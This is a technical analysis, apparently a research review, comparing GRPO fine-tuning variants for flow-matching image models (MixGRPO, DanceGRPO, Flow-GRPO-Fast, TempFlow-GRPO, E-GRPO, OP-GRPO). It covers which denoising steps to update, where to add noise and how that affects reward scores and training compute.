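*MixGRPO* concludes that reducing the subset "severely compromises model performance", which seems fair at four steps. The loss is probably larger than the table shows, because the 14-step run also updates only some of the steps. If 14 steps keep about 85% of the full HPS-v2.1 gain, as 12 of 20 did for Li and colleagues, then four steps keep about $0.49 \times 0.85 = 42\%$ of it. The same calculation gives about 57% for ImageReward. These estimates are rough because they multiply results from two teams with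 different settings.

On FLUX, updating only the first four of 25 steps was not enough either, whatever the early steps contribute in the HunyuanVideo-T2I ablation. Compared with updating four random steps, HPS-v2.1 was almost identical, PickScore was slightly higher, and the other two measures were lower.

### How far to trust the differences

Both reruns come from teams with a competing method to promote, so they may have put less effort into tuning the baseline. This matters most when a paper compares the baseline with its own method, and less when it compares two versions of the baseline, as here. But a large gap still helps *MixGRPO*'s case, because the paper motivates its new method with the failure of small random subsets. *MixGRPO* used one learning rate for all its experiments, and Li and colleagues also kept their settings the same across methods. However, the best learning rate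 for a four-step gradient may differ from the best one for a 14-step gradient.

Neither paper gives error bars for these scores, and Li and colleagues list a single random seed. The two runs that updated about 60% of the steps on FLUX differ by 0.003 on HPS-v2.1, 0.005 on PickScore, 0.081 on ImageReward and 0.035 on Unified Reward. Some of this comes from differences in set-up, such as the length of the rollout, so it isn't a measure of random variation. But it shows how much these scores can change for reasons unrelated to the number of updated steps.

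By this standard, the most convincing result is the 0.022 drop in HPS-v2.1 from 14 steps to four, which is seven times the difference between the teams. The ImageReward drop of 0.101 is only slightly larger than the difference between the teams. PickScore and Unified Reward provide little evidence. The whole Unified Reward gain from 14-step training was 0.027, which is less than the difference between the teams. The percentages for those two measures come from dividing one very small number by another, and PickScore's are also sensitive to rounding in the third decimal place.

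The 15% loss on HPS-v2.1 when updating 60% of the steps is less certain, because it is a difference of 0.007 in a single pair of runs, one of which was unstable.

The way *MixGRPO* generated its test images also complicates the comparison. To limit reward exploitation, it used the trained model for the early part of denoising and the original model for the rest, and its supplement says the baselines were treated the same way. It recommended using the trained model for the first 80% of denoising. If the DanceGRPO runs used that split, the original model handled the last five of the 25 steps, and the scores leave out any improvement that training made there. Random subsets make about a fifth of their updates on those five steps, while the first-four run makes none, so this test should slightly favour the first-four run. For a model trained with *MixGRPO*'s own method, raising the trained model's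 share from 80% to 100% changed HPS-v2.1 by only 0.003 but lowered Unified Reward by 0.033, which is another reason to ignore small differences in Unified Reward.

### Noise could explain the loss

Random subsets are unbiased, so noise is a likely cause of the lower reward. A rough calculation suggests that noise could account for a drop of about this size, but the calculation is new and has not been tested directly.

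Suppose the gradients from different steps are uncorrelated, as the argument about fresh noise suggests, and that noise makes up most of each gradient. The average over $K$ steps then has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, while its useful part stays the same. AdamW divides by the typical size, so each weight update makes useful progress in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. With the learning rate and the number of weight updates fixed, the progress with fewer steps, as a share of the progress with more, should be

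$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{14}} \approx 53\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{12}{20}} \approx 77\%.$$

In the first comparison, 49% of the reward gain survived on HPS-v2.1 and 71% on ImageReward. In the second, the figures were 85% and 81%. These are close to the prediction, considering how crude its assumptions are. Reward also tends to flatten as training goes on, so a slower run would keep more of the final gain than its share of the progress. This fits with three of the four figures being above the prediction.

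The agreement could be a coincidence, since it rests on only two comparisons. If *MixGRPO*'s code updated the weights after every denoising step, the 14-step run would have made 3.5 times as many weight updates as the four-step run, which could explain the difference in reward instead. Repeating the four-step run with a learning rate about 1.9 times as high would test the noise explanation. If noise is the problem and training stays stable, the run should recover much of the lost reward.

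### Equal iterations are not equal compute

In all these comparisons, each run has the same number of iterations, and so the same number of images and reward calls. This is fair when scoring images is the main expense. For a developer who pays for GPU time, it is biased against runs that update fewer steps, because they finish sooner.

At the speeds in *MixGRPO*, 300 iterations take about 24 hours with 14 updated steps and 12.5 hours with four. The four-step run ends with 71% of the 14-step run's final gain on ImageReward and 49% on HPS-v2.1. After 12.5 hours, the 14-step run would have reached iteration 154. If its reward rose in a straight line, it would already have 51% of its final gain. Reward usually rises fastest at the start, so the 14-step run was probably well ahead on HPS-v2.1 by then. On ImageReward the two may have been close.

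The 60% default does better by the same reasoning. Li and colleagues' 12-step run took 67% as long as the run with all 20 steps and kept 85% of the HPS-v2.1 gain. The 20-step run would have been at iteration 202 when the 12-step run finished, and would have needed 85% of its final gain by then to match it. It might have had that much, or a little less.

The square-root rule gives a way to compare speeds more generally. If an iteration takes $F + cK$ seconds, then progress per second is proportional to

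$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{F + cK},$$

which is largest at $K = F/c$, when the updates take as long as the rollout and the other fixed work. With the timings for FLUX in *MixGRPO*, that happens at about seven steps. The curve is quite flat around the peak. Four steps and 14 steps come within 4% of each other, and updating all 25 would be about 13% slower than updating 14. On this estimate, the choice between four random steps and 14 matters much less for early progress per hour than for the reward after a fixed number of iterations.

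The four-step run might not reach the same final score if it ran for 24 hours. *MixGRPO* stopped it at 300 iterations, and its reward might have kept rising or levelled off. A fair test would give both runs the same GPU hours and plot their full reward curves against time.

### Other models

Direct tests of random subset size seem rare, even though Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers in the line of research that Flow-GRPO started. The tests above cover only HunyuanVideo-T2I and FLUX.

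The closest 2026 result comes from *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, which proposes a variant of Flow-GRPO with a separate reward for each step. It varied the number of denoising steps with added noise (the noise window) over 2,400 training steps. A smaller window shortened training, but performance dropped sharply when the window shrank to four steps. Four steps were also too few in the *MixGRPO* reruns, but this result is not a replication because the method uses a noise window and step-by-step rewards.

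For video, the evidence is successful training with the default of updating 60% of steps. Xue and colleagues raised HunyuanVideo's motion-quality score from 1.37 to 3.85 this way, but they report no video run that updates every step. Video updates take especially large amounts of compute, so using a smaller subset would save the most compute there.

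## Why does it help to add noise only at the steps being updated?

When a trainer adds noise at all 25 steps of a rollout but updates only four of them, chosen at random, the noise at the other 21 still affects the reward. If the noise at each step contributes equally, 84% of the variation in reward within a group comes from steps that receive no gradient.

Adding noise at steps that aren't being updated makes the credit problem worse. An image may score well because of a lucky draw at step 3, while the trainer updates steps 8, 12, 17 and 20 and gives all four the high advantage. The gradient stays unbiased, but the model needs more images to learn the same thing. In *G²RPO*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) attribute slow, unstable training to this weak link between the reward and any single step.

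An image can also finish with a good score even if some denoising steps made it worse. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward partway through denoising by having the model predict the finished image from each intermediate latent, then scoring that prediction. For two images generated from the same prompt, the estimated reward dropped at different steps, but the final scores were nearly the same. A trainer that gives every step the advantage computed from the final score would reinforce the steps that lowered the reward along with the steps that raised it again.

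Adding no noise at the skipped steps makes it easier to tell how the updated steps affect the reward. If the images in a group start from the same noise, all the differences between them then come from the updated steps. When several updated steps share one reward, their separate effects may still be unclear.

### How much clearer the signal becomes

A toy case shows the size of the effect. All images in a group start from the same noise, and the sampler adds fresh noise at $n$ steps. Each noisy step adds an independent amount $z_t$ to the final reward $R$, and all these amounts have the same variance $s^2$. The variance of the reward is then $n s^2$, and the correlation between one step's contribution and the reward is

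$$\operatorname{corr}(z_t, R) = \frac{s^2}{s \cdot s\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The correlation is 0.2 with 25 noisy steps, 0.5 with four, and 1 with one. If the contributions follow a normal distribution, then with $n$ noisy steps the trainer needs $n+1$ images before the expected learning signal for one step is as large as its standard error. That means 26 images for 25 noisy steps, five images for four steps, and two images for one step. In practice, groups have 12 or 24 images.

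A trainer with a four-step window learns about four steps at once. These figures don't account for that, so they seem to favour a single noisy step. A fairer measure is the correlation between the reward and the combined contribution of all $K$ updated steps, which is $\sqrt{K/n}$.

| Noisy steps | Updated steps | Correlation of reward with one updated step | Correlation with all updated steps together |
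|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 25 | 14 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column also gives a rough prediction of training speed. For random subsets of a fully noisy rollout, AdamW's progress per weight update was proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ by a simple noise argument. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the useful part of each step's gradient shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while its noise stays about the same. Progress per update is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{K/n}$.

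By this estimate, a four-step window makes 2.5 times as much progress per update as four random steps of a fully noisy rollout. It makes as much progress as updating all 25 steps would, in about a third of the time on the extrapolated FLUX timings. Window size should make little difference to progress per update. The estimate is a new calculation and depends on the assumptions of the toy case.

The least realistic of those assumptions is that every step contributes equally. Savani and colleagues measured how much each denoising step changed the estimated PickScore on 256 prompts, and found the largest changes at early steps. Four early steps would therefore account for more than 16% of the variation in reward, and four late steps for less. The contributions also aren't independent, because a late step starts from a latent shaped by earlier noise draws.

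The benefit in the toy case also depends on the images sharing the same starting noise. If each image had its own starting noise, and this mattered as much as all 25 sampling steps together, the correlation for one step in a four-step window would fall from 0.5 to $1/\sqrt{29} \approx 0.19$, and most of the benefit would disappear.

Adding noise only within a window of steps has drawbacks that the correlations don't measure. In the toy case, the spread of rewards with four noisy steps is only 40% of the spread with 25. Dividing by the spread restores the scale, but it also magnifies any random error in the scoring program. The group also contains no alternatives at the other 21 steps, so training can't identify any that would have scored better.

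### How MixGRPO places the noise

MixGRPO puts the idea into practice with a window of four consecutive steps. One training iteration on FLUX runs as follows:

1. The trainer saves a copy of the current weights, which it uses to generate images and later to compute the probability ratios.
2. For each prompt, the sampler draws one starting noise and gives it to all 12 images.
3. Each image goes through 25 denoising steps. The sampler uses the SDE update inside the window and the ODE update everywhere else.
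4. The reward models score the finished images. The trainer normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with equal weight, and limits the total advantage to between −5 and 5.
5. The trainer computes the clipped GRPO loss at the four window steps and updates the weights.

After every 25 iterations the window moves one step later.

The window covers the same steps for all 12 images. If one image had noise at the first four steps and another at the last four, their rewards would differ partly because of where the noise was, and the advantage would reflect that difference as well as the random draws. *MixGRPO* treats using the same window for every image as essential for an unbiased advantage.

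The sampler can switch between the SDE and the ODE with little effect on what the model generates, because the two give nearly the same distributions of latents. The supplement to *MixGRPO* proves that the distributions are identical for infinitely small steps.

### What MixGRPO gained

The main experiment on FLUX used the same four rewards and 32 GPUs as the DanceGRPO reruns. It ran for at most 300 iterations, with one image per GPU in each batch and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and the test used 400 prompts. MixGRPO scored 0.367 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.629 on ImageReward. DanceGRPO, which added noise at every step and updated 14 random steps, scored 0.356 and 1.436 and took nearly twice as long per iteration.

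That comparison changes the number of updated steps, their position and where noise is added. Two other pairs of runs come closer to isolating the effect of noise placement, because both runs in each pair update four steps in similar places.

| Updated steps | Noise | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | All 25 steps | 0.333 | 0.229 | 1.235 | 3.325 |
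| First 4 | Only those 4 | 0.354 | 0.234 | 1.580 | 3.403 |
| Random 4 | All 25 steps | 0.334 | 0.225 | 1.335 | 3.374 |
| Random 4 | Only those 4 | 0.365 | 0.237 | 1.513 | 3.388 |

Adding noise only at the updated steps improved all four scores in both pairs. It multiplied the HPS-v2.1 gain over the model before fine-tuning by 2.1 for the first four steps and 2.5 for random steps. For ImageReward, the factors were 3.3 and 1.7. The toy case predicts a factor of 2.5 throughout, which is about the right size, but four ratios from single runs can't confirm it. The second pair is also an imperfect match, because the random window covers four consecutive steps while DanceGRPO draws its four steps separately.

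MixGRPO's lead was much smaller when the developers trained on fewer rewards. With HPS-v2.1 alone, MixGRPO scored 0.373 and DanceGRPO 0.367. When CLIP score was added as a second reward, their HPS-v2.1 scores were 0.349 and 0.346. The reward may have been close to its ceiling in both runs, which would have given the slower method time to catch up. MixGRPO was still well ahead on ImageReward, which neither HPS-v2.1 run used for training, scoring 1.396 against 1.141.

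The results for different window sizes are harder to interpret. *MixGRPO* reports them in both the main text and the supplement, apparently for the same training and test data, but two of the three rows differ between the two.

| Window size | HPS-v2.1, main text | HPS-v2.1, supplement | ImageReward, main text | ImageReward, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 1.588 | 1.618 |
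| 4 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.629 | 1.629 |
| 6 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 1.547 | 1.624 |

For a six-step window, the two ImageReward values differ by 0.077. In the supplement, ImageReward varies by only 0.011 across windows of two to six steps. Four steps may be a sensible default, but the scores don't show that it is better than two or six. The scores fit the toy case's prediction that window size matters little.

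MixGRPO also reports a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using low-rank adaptation and ten-step rollouts. Flow-GRPO adds noise at all ten steps and updates them all, while MixGRPO did both at only four.

| Model | Updated steps | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 0.3066 | 0.2266 | 1.1630 |
| Flow-GRPO | 10 of 10 | 0.3312 | 0.2318 | 1.4572 |
| MixGRPO | 4 of 10 | 0.3416 | 0.2360 | 1.4854 |

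The toy case predicts a tie here, since the updated steps explain all the variation in reward in both runs. MixGRPO scored higher on all three measures, so either something else helped it or the comparison was uneven. It may well have been uneven. *MixGRPO* reports using officially released models as baselines, and the models that Liu and colleagues list for this purpose were trained for GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. MixGRPO, by contrast, was trained on all three measures in the table. If the Flow-GRPO row comes from the released PickScore model, we would expect its HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward scores to be lower.

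### A faster solver after the window

MixGRPO saves time on updates but still runs 25 network evaluations for every image. Outside the window, the trainer needs no step probabilities, so it can use any ODE solver, including one that takes fewer, larger steps. MixGRPO-Flash uses DPM-Solver++, which combines the network's current prediction with an earlier one to follow the curve of the path more closely.

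The fast solver runs only after the window. Its larger steps introduce numerical errors, and *MixGRPO* reports that errors made before the window grow once the sampler starts adding noise. This badly degrades the images and the rewards used for training. Errors after the window do less harm because the rest of the path is smooth and the solver can follow it accurately. The paper gives no scores for a run with the fast solver before the window, so the size of the damage is unknown.

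This restriction explains why the two Flash variants differ in speed. One keeps the window on the first four steps throughout training, so the fast solver can always compress the remaining 21 steps to four, for a total of eight. The other moves the window as usual and cannot compress the steps before it, so its rollouts get longer as training goes on, averaging 16 steps.

| Method | Rollout steps | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
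|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixGRPO | 25 | 150.8 | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 | 3.418 |
| Flash, moving window | 16 on average | 112.4 | 0.358 | 0.236 | 1.528 | 3.407 |
| Flash, first four steps | 8 | 83.3 | 0.357 | 0.232 | 1.624 | 3.402 |

The moving variant cuts the iteration time by 25% and the fixed one by 45%. The 71% saving in the paper's abstract is for the fixed variant compared with DanceGRPO at 14 updated steps. Both variants lose about 0.01 on HPS-v2.1. On ImageReward, the fixed variant almost matches the original even though it is faster than the moving one, which scores 0.1 below the original. This is strange if shorter rollouts lower the reward.

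Run-to-run variation could explain part of this. Elsewhere in the paper, the moving variant with the same average of 16 steps scores 0.362 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.578 on ImageReward. Those scores fell to 0.344 and 1.447 when its average rollout was cut to 13 steps, so there seems to be a limit to how far this variant's rollout can be shortened without lowering its scores. The fixed variant showed no clear decline between 12 steps and eight.

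### Flow-GRPO-Fast

Flow-GRPO-Fast takes the idea further by following a single deterministic path to a randomly chosen step, splitting it there to produce a group of images, and training only on the one or two noisy steps that follow the split.

Credit assignment is simple when only one step adds noise. Every image in the group has the same history up to that step and follows a fixed rule afterwards, so any difference in reward must come from the noise drawn there. The correlation in the toy model is exactly 1, although real rewards aren't a sum of independent contributions.

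The shared history also reduces the computation needed for the update. All the images in the group enter the first noisy step with the same latent, so the network makes the same prediction for each of them at that step. Zhou and colleagues use this in their one-step method to avoid running the network separately for each image.

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues added reward curves for Flow-GRPO-Fast to their repository page, with PickScore as the reward. Updating two steps did better than ordinary Flow-GRPO with ten, and updating only one did slightly worse than it. The curves are plotted against training epochs, so they don't show the time saved by shorter updates, and both fast versions would look better plotted against hours.

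These curves cover only one reward, and the page has no final scores or repeated runs. The two-step version is "comparable" to Flow-GRPO according to the page's update log, but better according to the main description. A safe reading is that the two perform about equally well, which agrees with the toy case, where full updating and any fully updated window make equal progress per update. Training may also crash unless the clip range is small, according to the page, and one-step training has collapsed on video.

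Zhou and colleagues tested adding noise at one step at a time on FLUX, with 16-step rollouts. For each prompt, their method generates eight groups of 12 images. The first group has noise only at the first step, the second only at the second step, and so on up to the eighth. The method then updates all eight steps, each from its own group. Their full method also scores every image at several levels of solver detail, but they report results without that addition.

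| Rewards used in training | Method | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.228 | 1.233 |
| HPS-v2.1 | MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.225 | 1.266 |
| HPS-v2.1 | One noisy step per group | 0.376 | 0.228 | 1.286 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | DanceGRPO | 0.331 | 0.227 | 1.128 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | MixGRPO | 0.363 | 0.230 | 1.436 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | One noisy step per group | 0.372 | 0.234 | 1.421 |

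Both methods that confine the noise beat DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 by a wide margin, which gives MixGRPO's result some support from another team. Neither is consistently ahead of the other, even though the one-step method learns from 96 scored images per prompt in each iteration, compared with 12 in an ordinary group. Its rollouts take about 1,100 network evaluations per prompt, by a count from Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode, while 12 ordinary 16-step images take 192. Cutting the noisy steps from 25 to four seems to give most of the benefit, and going from four to one adds little.

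### Cleaner images are a rival explanation

Better credit assignment may explain some of these gains, but turning off noise at most steps also gives the reward models cleaner images to score. Each noisy step in a 25-step rollout introduces a small discretisation error, and these errors can make the finished image look grainy. Savani and colleagues point out that reward models were trained on clean images, so the grain makes their scores less reliable. *MixGRPO* adds that the diffusion model may learn to produce textures that the reward model happens to score highly.

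The steps at which noise is added affect the images even without training. *Semantic-First* (2026) tested this on a fixed FLUX model for emotional images. Deterministic sampling gave a CLIP score of 29.27. Adding noise at the first four of 25 steps lowered the score to 27.91, while adding it at four steps near the end lowered it only to 29.08. The standard deviation over three seeds was about 0.25, so the early noise clearly reduced prompt alignment. Adding noise at all 25 steps would normally reduce it more than either of these, but the experiment did not test this.

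Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS) makes it possible to test the effect of image quality separately. It still adds random noise, but adjusts the other terms in the update so that the latent keeps the mixture of image and noise that the network expects. *MixGRPO* compared CPS with ordinary SDE sampling in a four-step window, training on three rewards. CPS raised HPS-v2.1 from 0.3648 to 0.3692 and ImageReward from 1.5901 to 1.6449. The HPS-v2.1 gain of 0.0044 is small compared with the gain of 0.021 to 0.031 from confining the noise in the matched pairs.

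That is not conclusive, because a four-step window leaves little grain to remove. Removing the grain from a rollout with noise at every step is a better test. *Precise* (2026) did this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by replacing DanceGRPO's sampling formula with one that follows the SDE more accurately over large steps. After 3,000 iterations with ten-step rollouts, HPS-v2.1 was 0.037 higher and ImageReward 0.151 higher than with the original formula. The HPS-v2.1 gain is larger than the gain from adding noise only at the updated steps on FLUX, although the models and training lengths differ.

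Even this test changed two things, because the developers also roughly doubled DanceGRPO's default amount of noise. They could do this because the more accurate formula kept training stable with more noise. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that confining noise to one step let them use a higher noise setting. More noise at an updated step produces a wider range of alternatives to compare during training, and could raise the reward without improving credit assignment or image quality.

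Flow-GRPO-Fast has the same problem, because it differs from ordinary Flow-GRPO in three ways at once: it has fewer noisy steps, cleaner images and fewer updated steps. The faster settings that Liu and colleagues now recommend combine a window with CPS and also drop classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt but requires an extra network evaluation per step. A developer who adopts these settings may get faster training, but can't tell how much of the speed-up comes from the window.

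## Is it better to update early, late or randomly chosen steps?

Early steps are usually the best choice when a trainer can update only a few steps of an image model and the reward is a human-preference score. Updating only the first few loses part of the gain, though, and the best runs start with early steps and move towards the middle of the chain. Late steps are more useful when the reward depends on fine detail, when a robot has to move precisely, or when the whole chain is very short. Random steps are a reasonable default for a developer who knows little about the reward.

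### Early noise changes the reward most

In *TempFlow-GRPO* (ICLR 2026), He, Fu and colleagues tested how much a step matters by adding noise only at that step and measuring how widely PickScore varied. They used 200 prompts, with 24 images in each group. The standard deviation was highest for noise at the first three steps and close to zero from the seventh to the ninth. This fits the usual explanation that early noise can change the layout or even the objects in an image, while late noise changes only its texture.

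A wide spread of rewards shows that a step has room to explore. It doesn't show that training there would help more. Suppose the sampler adds noise $s_k\epsilon$ at step $k$, where $s_k = \sigma_t\sqrt{h}$, and denoises deterministically afterwards. If the noise is small, the final reward is roughly

$$R \approx R_0 + s_k\,\epsilon \cdot g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the final reward with respect to the latent after that step. The standard deviation of the reward is then $s_k\lVert g_k\rVert$. GRPO divides by this number, so the advantage is $A = \epsilon\cdot g_k/\lVert g_k\rVert$, and

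$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon A] = \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert}.$$

As He and colleagues point out, this vector has the same length at every step. The spread of rewards has cancelled out.

The possible benefit from training depends instead on the reward spread divided by the amount of noise. This ratio is approximately $\lVert g_k\rVert$, and an update that moves the mean at step $k$ by a small distance $\delta$ in the best direction raises the expected reward by about $\delta\lVert g_k\rVert$. He and colleagues plotted the spread next to the noise level and found that the two follow each other closely. If they were exactly proportional, $\lVert g_k\rVert$ would be the same everywhere, and moving the mean by a given distance would be equally useful at any step. The early peak in spread would come entirely from the sampler, because Flow-GRPO's schedule adds about nine times as much noise at $t=0.9$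 as at $t=0.1$. This inference is new and rests on a small-noise approximation that is least accurate at the early steps, so it doesn't prove that all steps are equally valuable, but it does mean that the plot alone can't show which steps are best to update.

One advantage of a wide spread in rewards is that the differences are more likely to be meaningful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *E-GRPO* that noise at a late step changed the reward only about as much as adding 10% random noise to the finished image. GRPO's rescaling magnifies these tiny differences even when they are meaningless.

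*TempFlow-GRPO* generates a separate group of images at every denoising step and weights each step's loss by the amount of noise added there, which offsets the larger gradients that late steps would otherwise produce. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps. Flow-GRPO scored 0.88 after the same number and needed 5,600 to reach 0.95. *TempFlow-GRPO* attributes a rise from 0.82 to 0.92 at 1,200 training steps to the weighting. With PickScore as the reward, it finished about 1.7% above Flow-GRPO and about 1% above a version of Flow-GRPO with better reward normalisation.

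These results are good evidence for treating steps differently, but the method still updates all of them. He and colleagues also tried limiting both the added noise and the training to the first four or six steps. The weighting helped there too, without extra computation, but performance was lower than with the full chain.

### Starting early and moving on

*MixGRPO* tests the position of the updated steps more directly. On FLUX, it compares keeping its four-step window frozen on the first four steps, moving it to a random position at every iteration, and moving it along the chain as usual.

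| Window | Time between moves | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen on first 4 | Never moves | 0.354 | 0.234 | 1.580 | 3.403 |
| Random | One iteration | 0.365 | 0.237 | 1.513 | 3.388 |
| Moving | Shrinks linearly | 0.365 | 0.235 | 1.566 | 3.382 |
| Moving | Shrinks exponentially | 0.360 | 0.239 | 1.632 | 3.416 |
| Moving | Constant, 25 iterations | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 | 3.418 |

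The frozen early window scores higher than the random one on ImageReward and Unified Reward but lower on HPS-v2.1 and PickScore. The window that moves at a constant rate scores at least as high as both on every measure.

*MixGRPO* reports no repeated seeds, but two of its runs are nearly repeats. In the exponential schedule, the interval between moves stays constant until the window has advanced 13 steps, then starts to shrink. With an initial interval of 20 iterations, this schedule is identical to a constant 20-iteration schedule for the first 280 of 300 iterations. The constant run scored 0.366 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.610 on ImageReward, while the exponential run scored 0.360 and 1.632. Elsewhere the paper gives the initial interval as 25, which would make the exponential schedule match the table's constant 25-iteration run throughout, but those HPS-v2.1 scores still differ by 0.007. Differences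 of this size are therefore probably variation between runs.

By that standard, the 0.011 difference on HPS-v2.1 between the frozen and random windows is weak evidence. The 0.067 difference on ImageReward is more convincing, mainly because it recurs. *MixGRPO* repeated the comparison with training prompts from Pick-a-Pic and tested both sets of models on both sets of prompts. The frozen window scored higher on ImageReward in all four combinations. The random window scored higher on HPS-v2.1 in three and lower in the fourth.

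The moving window works well partly because it stays on the earlier steps; at its usual speed, it never reaches the last ten. *ReCAST* (2026) describes both MixGRPO's window and TempFlow-GRPO's weighting as ways of concentrating the reward signal on high-noise steps. *MixGRPO* also tested other speeds, which change how far the window moves. In the table below, the last step updated is calculated from the schedule, and each model's test prompts come from the same collection as its training prompts. HPDv2 is the prompt collection that accompanies HPS-v2.

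| Window | Last step updated | HPS-v2.1, HPDv2 | ImageReward, HPDv2 | HPS-v2.1, Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4 | 0.354 | 1.580 | 0.346 | 1.601 |
| Moves every 30 iterations | 13 | 0.350 | 1.589 | 0.355 | 1.609 |
| Moves every 25 iterations | 15 | 0.367 | 1.629 | 0.365 | 1.618 |
| Moves every 20 iterations | 18 | 0.366 | 1.610 | 0.361 | 1.615 |
| Moves every 15 iterations | 23 | 0.366 | 1.509 | 0.358 | 1.610 |
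| Random | 25 | 0.365 | 1.513 | 0.349 | 1.524 |

Stopping around step 15 worked best with both sets of prompts. Continuing to step 23 didn't help, and with HPDv2 it lowered ImageReward to the level of the random window. That drop almost disappeared with Pick-a-Pic, so it may have been due to chance. A slower window stops earlier in the chain but also gets more training at each position, and *MixGRPO* attributes the poor result at 30 iterations to training too long in one place. The table doesn't separate these two effects.

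The moving window goes through the steps in order and skips the last ten, while the random window jumps around the whole chain. Confining the random window to the first 15 steps would show whether the order itself matters. *MixGRPO* also doesn't test a window fixed on late steps, so it can't show how well a model would learn from those alone.

### Training on the late half alone

In *E-GRPO*, Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 with 16-step rollouts, updating the first four steps, the first eight, the last eight or all 16 in separate runs.

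| Updated steps | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.231 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 | 0.231 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.231 | 1.250 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 1.169 |

Training on the first eight steps gave the highest HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward scores. Training on the last eight raised HPS-v2.1 by 0.046, which is 58% of the gain from the first eight and 84% of the gain from all 16, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the drop when they call it dramatic. On ImageReward, which wasn't a training reward, the last eight did as well as the first four and better than all 16. The last eight also preserved the CLIP score best. Late steps seem less efficient than early ones here, but still useful.

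The four runs may differ in more than which steps they updated. The result for the first-eight run is identical to that of the complete E-GRPO method, so that run includes a way of merging steps that the others may lack. E-GRPO also generates a separate group of images for each updated step. If all four runs did this with groups of the same size, the run that updated every step used four times as many images as the first-four run, and only the two eight-step runs used the same number.

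The result for all 16 steps is surprising, because DanceGRPO and *TempFlow-GRPO* both found that training on the full chain worked better than training on a short early section. *TempFlow-GRPO*'s loss weighting may explain why its result differs. If late steps dominate an unweighted gradient, removing them could help, but there would be less reason to remove them if the weighting had already reduced their influence. DanceGRPO has no such weighting, but its early section was shorter, at 30% of the chain. Repeating the E-GRPO comparison with weighted losses would test the weighting explanation.

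### Late steps may just need more noise

E-GRPO chooses its steps by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a Gaussian denoising step in $d$ dimensions, the entropy is

$$h(t) = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\right),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the size of the step. Nothing in this formula depends on the prompt, the network or the reward. A "high-entropy step" is simply a step at which the sampler adds a lot of noise, and with the usual schedule those are the early ones.

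E-GRPO adds more noise by merging consecutive low-noise steps into one longer step, since the standard deviation of the noise grows with $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, a step of size 0.1 from $t=0.5$ adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. Merging four such steps doubles the standard deviation to 0.44. E-GRPO merges just enough steps to pass a fixed entropy threshold, because too much noise would make the range of outcomes too wide to explore with one group of images.

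In *E-GRPO*'s example images, adding noise at the sixth step produced nearly identical pictures, while adding it at a merged step from the same position produced clearly different ones. In training, adaptive merging scored 0.391 on HPS-v2.1, while always merging two, four or six steps scored 0.382, 0.374 and 0.337. E-GRPO trains only on the first half of the 16 steps, which includes the sixth, so it is still unknown whether merging would make the last few steps equally useful.

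*DenseGRPO* (2026) keeps the steps separate and sets a different noise level for each. It finds that a single noise setting for the whole chain, whether 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, gives an unsuitable range of exploration at some steps. It also gives each step its own reward, by finishing the image deterministically from each intermediate latent and scoring the result. Both methods suggest that some of the drawbacks of updating late steps come from the standard noise schedule.

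### Old samples cause trouble at late steps

Late steps also have a numerical problem, which matters most when a trainer reuses old images. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves high-scoring images from earlier in training and mixes them into later groups. An older version of the model made these images, so the method corrects for the difference by weighting each image's contribution by the product of the probability ratios of its denoising steps.

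Suppose the current model's mean at one step differs from the older model's by $\delta$, and the older model added noise $s\epsilon$. The log of the ratio is then

$$\log \rho = \frac{\epsilon\cdot\delta}{s} - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

The problem comes from dividing by $s$, which is about nine times smaller at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.9$ with Flow-GRPO's schedule and equal steps. At $t=0.1$, the same $\delta$ therefore makes the first term about nine times as large and the second about 81 times as large. A slight change in the model can make one late step outweigh the rest of the chain. *OP-GRPO* found that the log-probabilities of reused samples stayed fairly steady for most of the chain, then fell sharply over the last few steps.

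OP-GRPO keeps the old path only up to a cut-off and has the current model denoise from there. Without this truncation, training became unstable, though the evidence is training curves without final scores. Removing the correction made training diverge.

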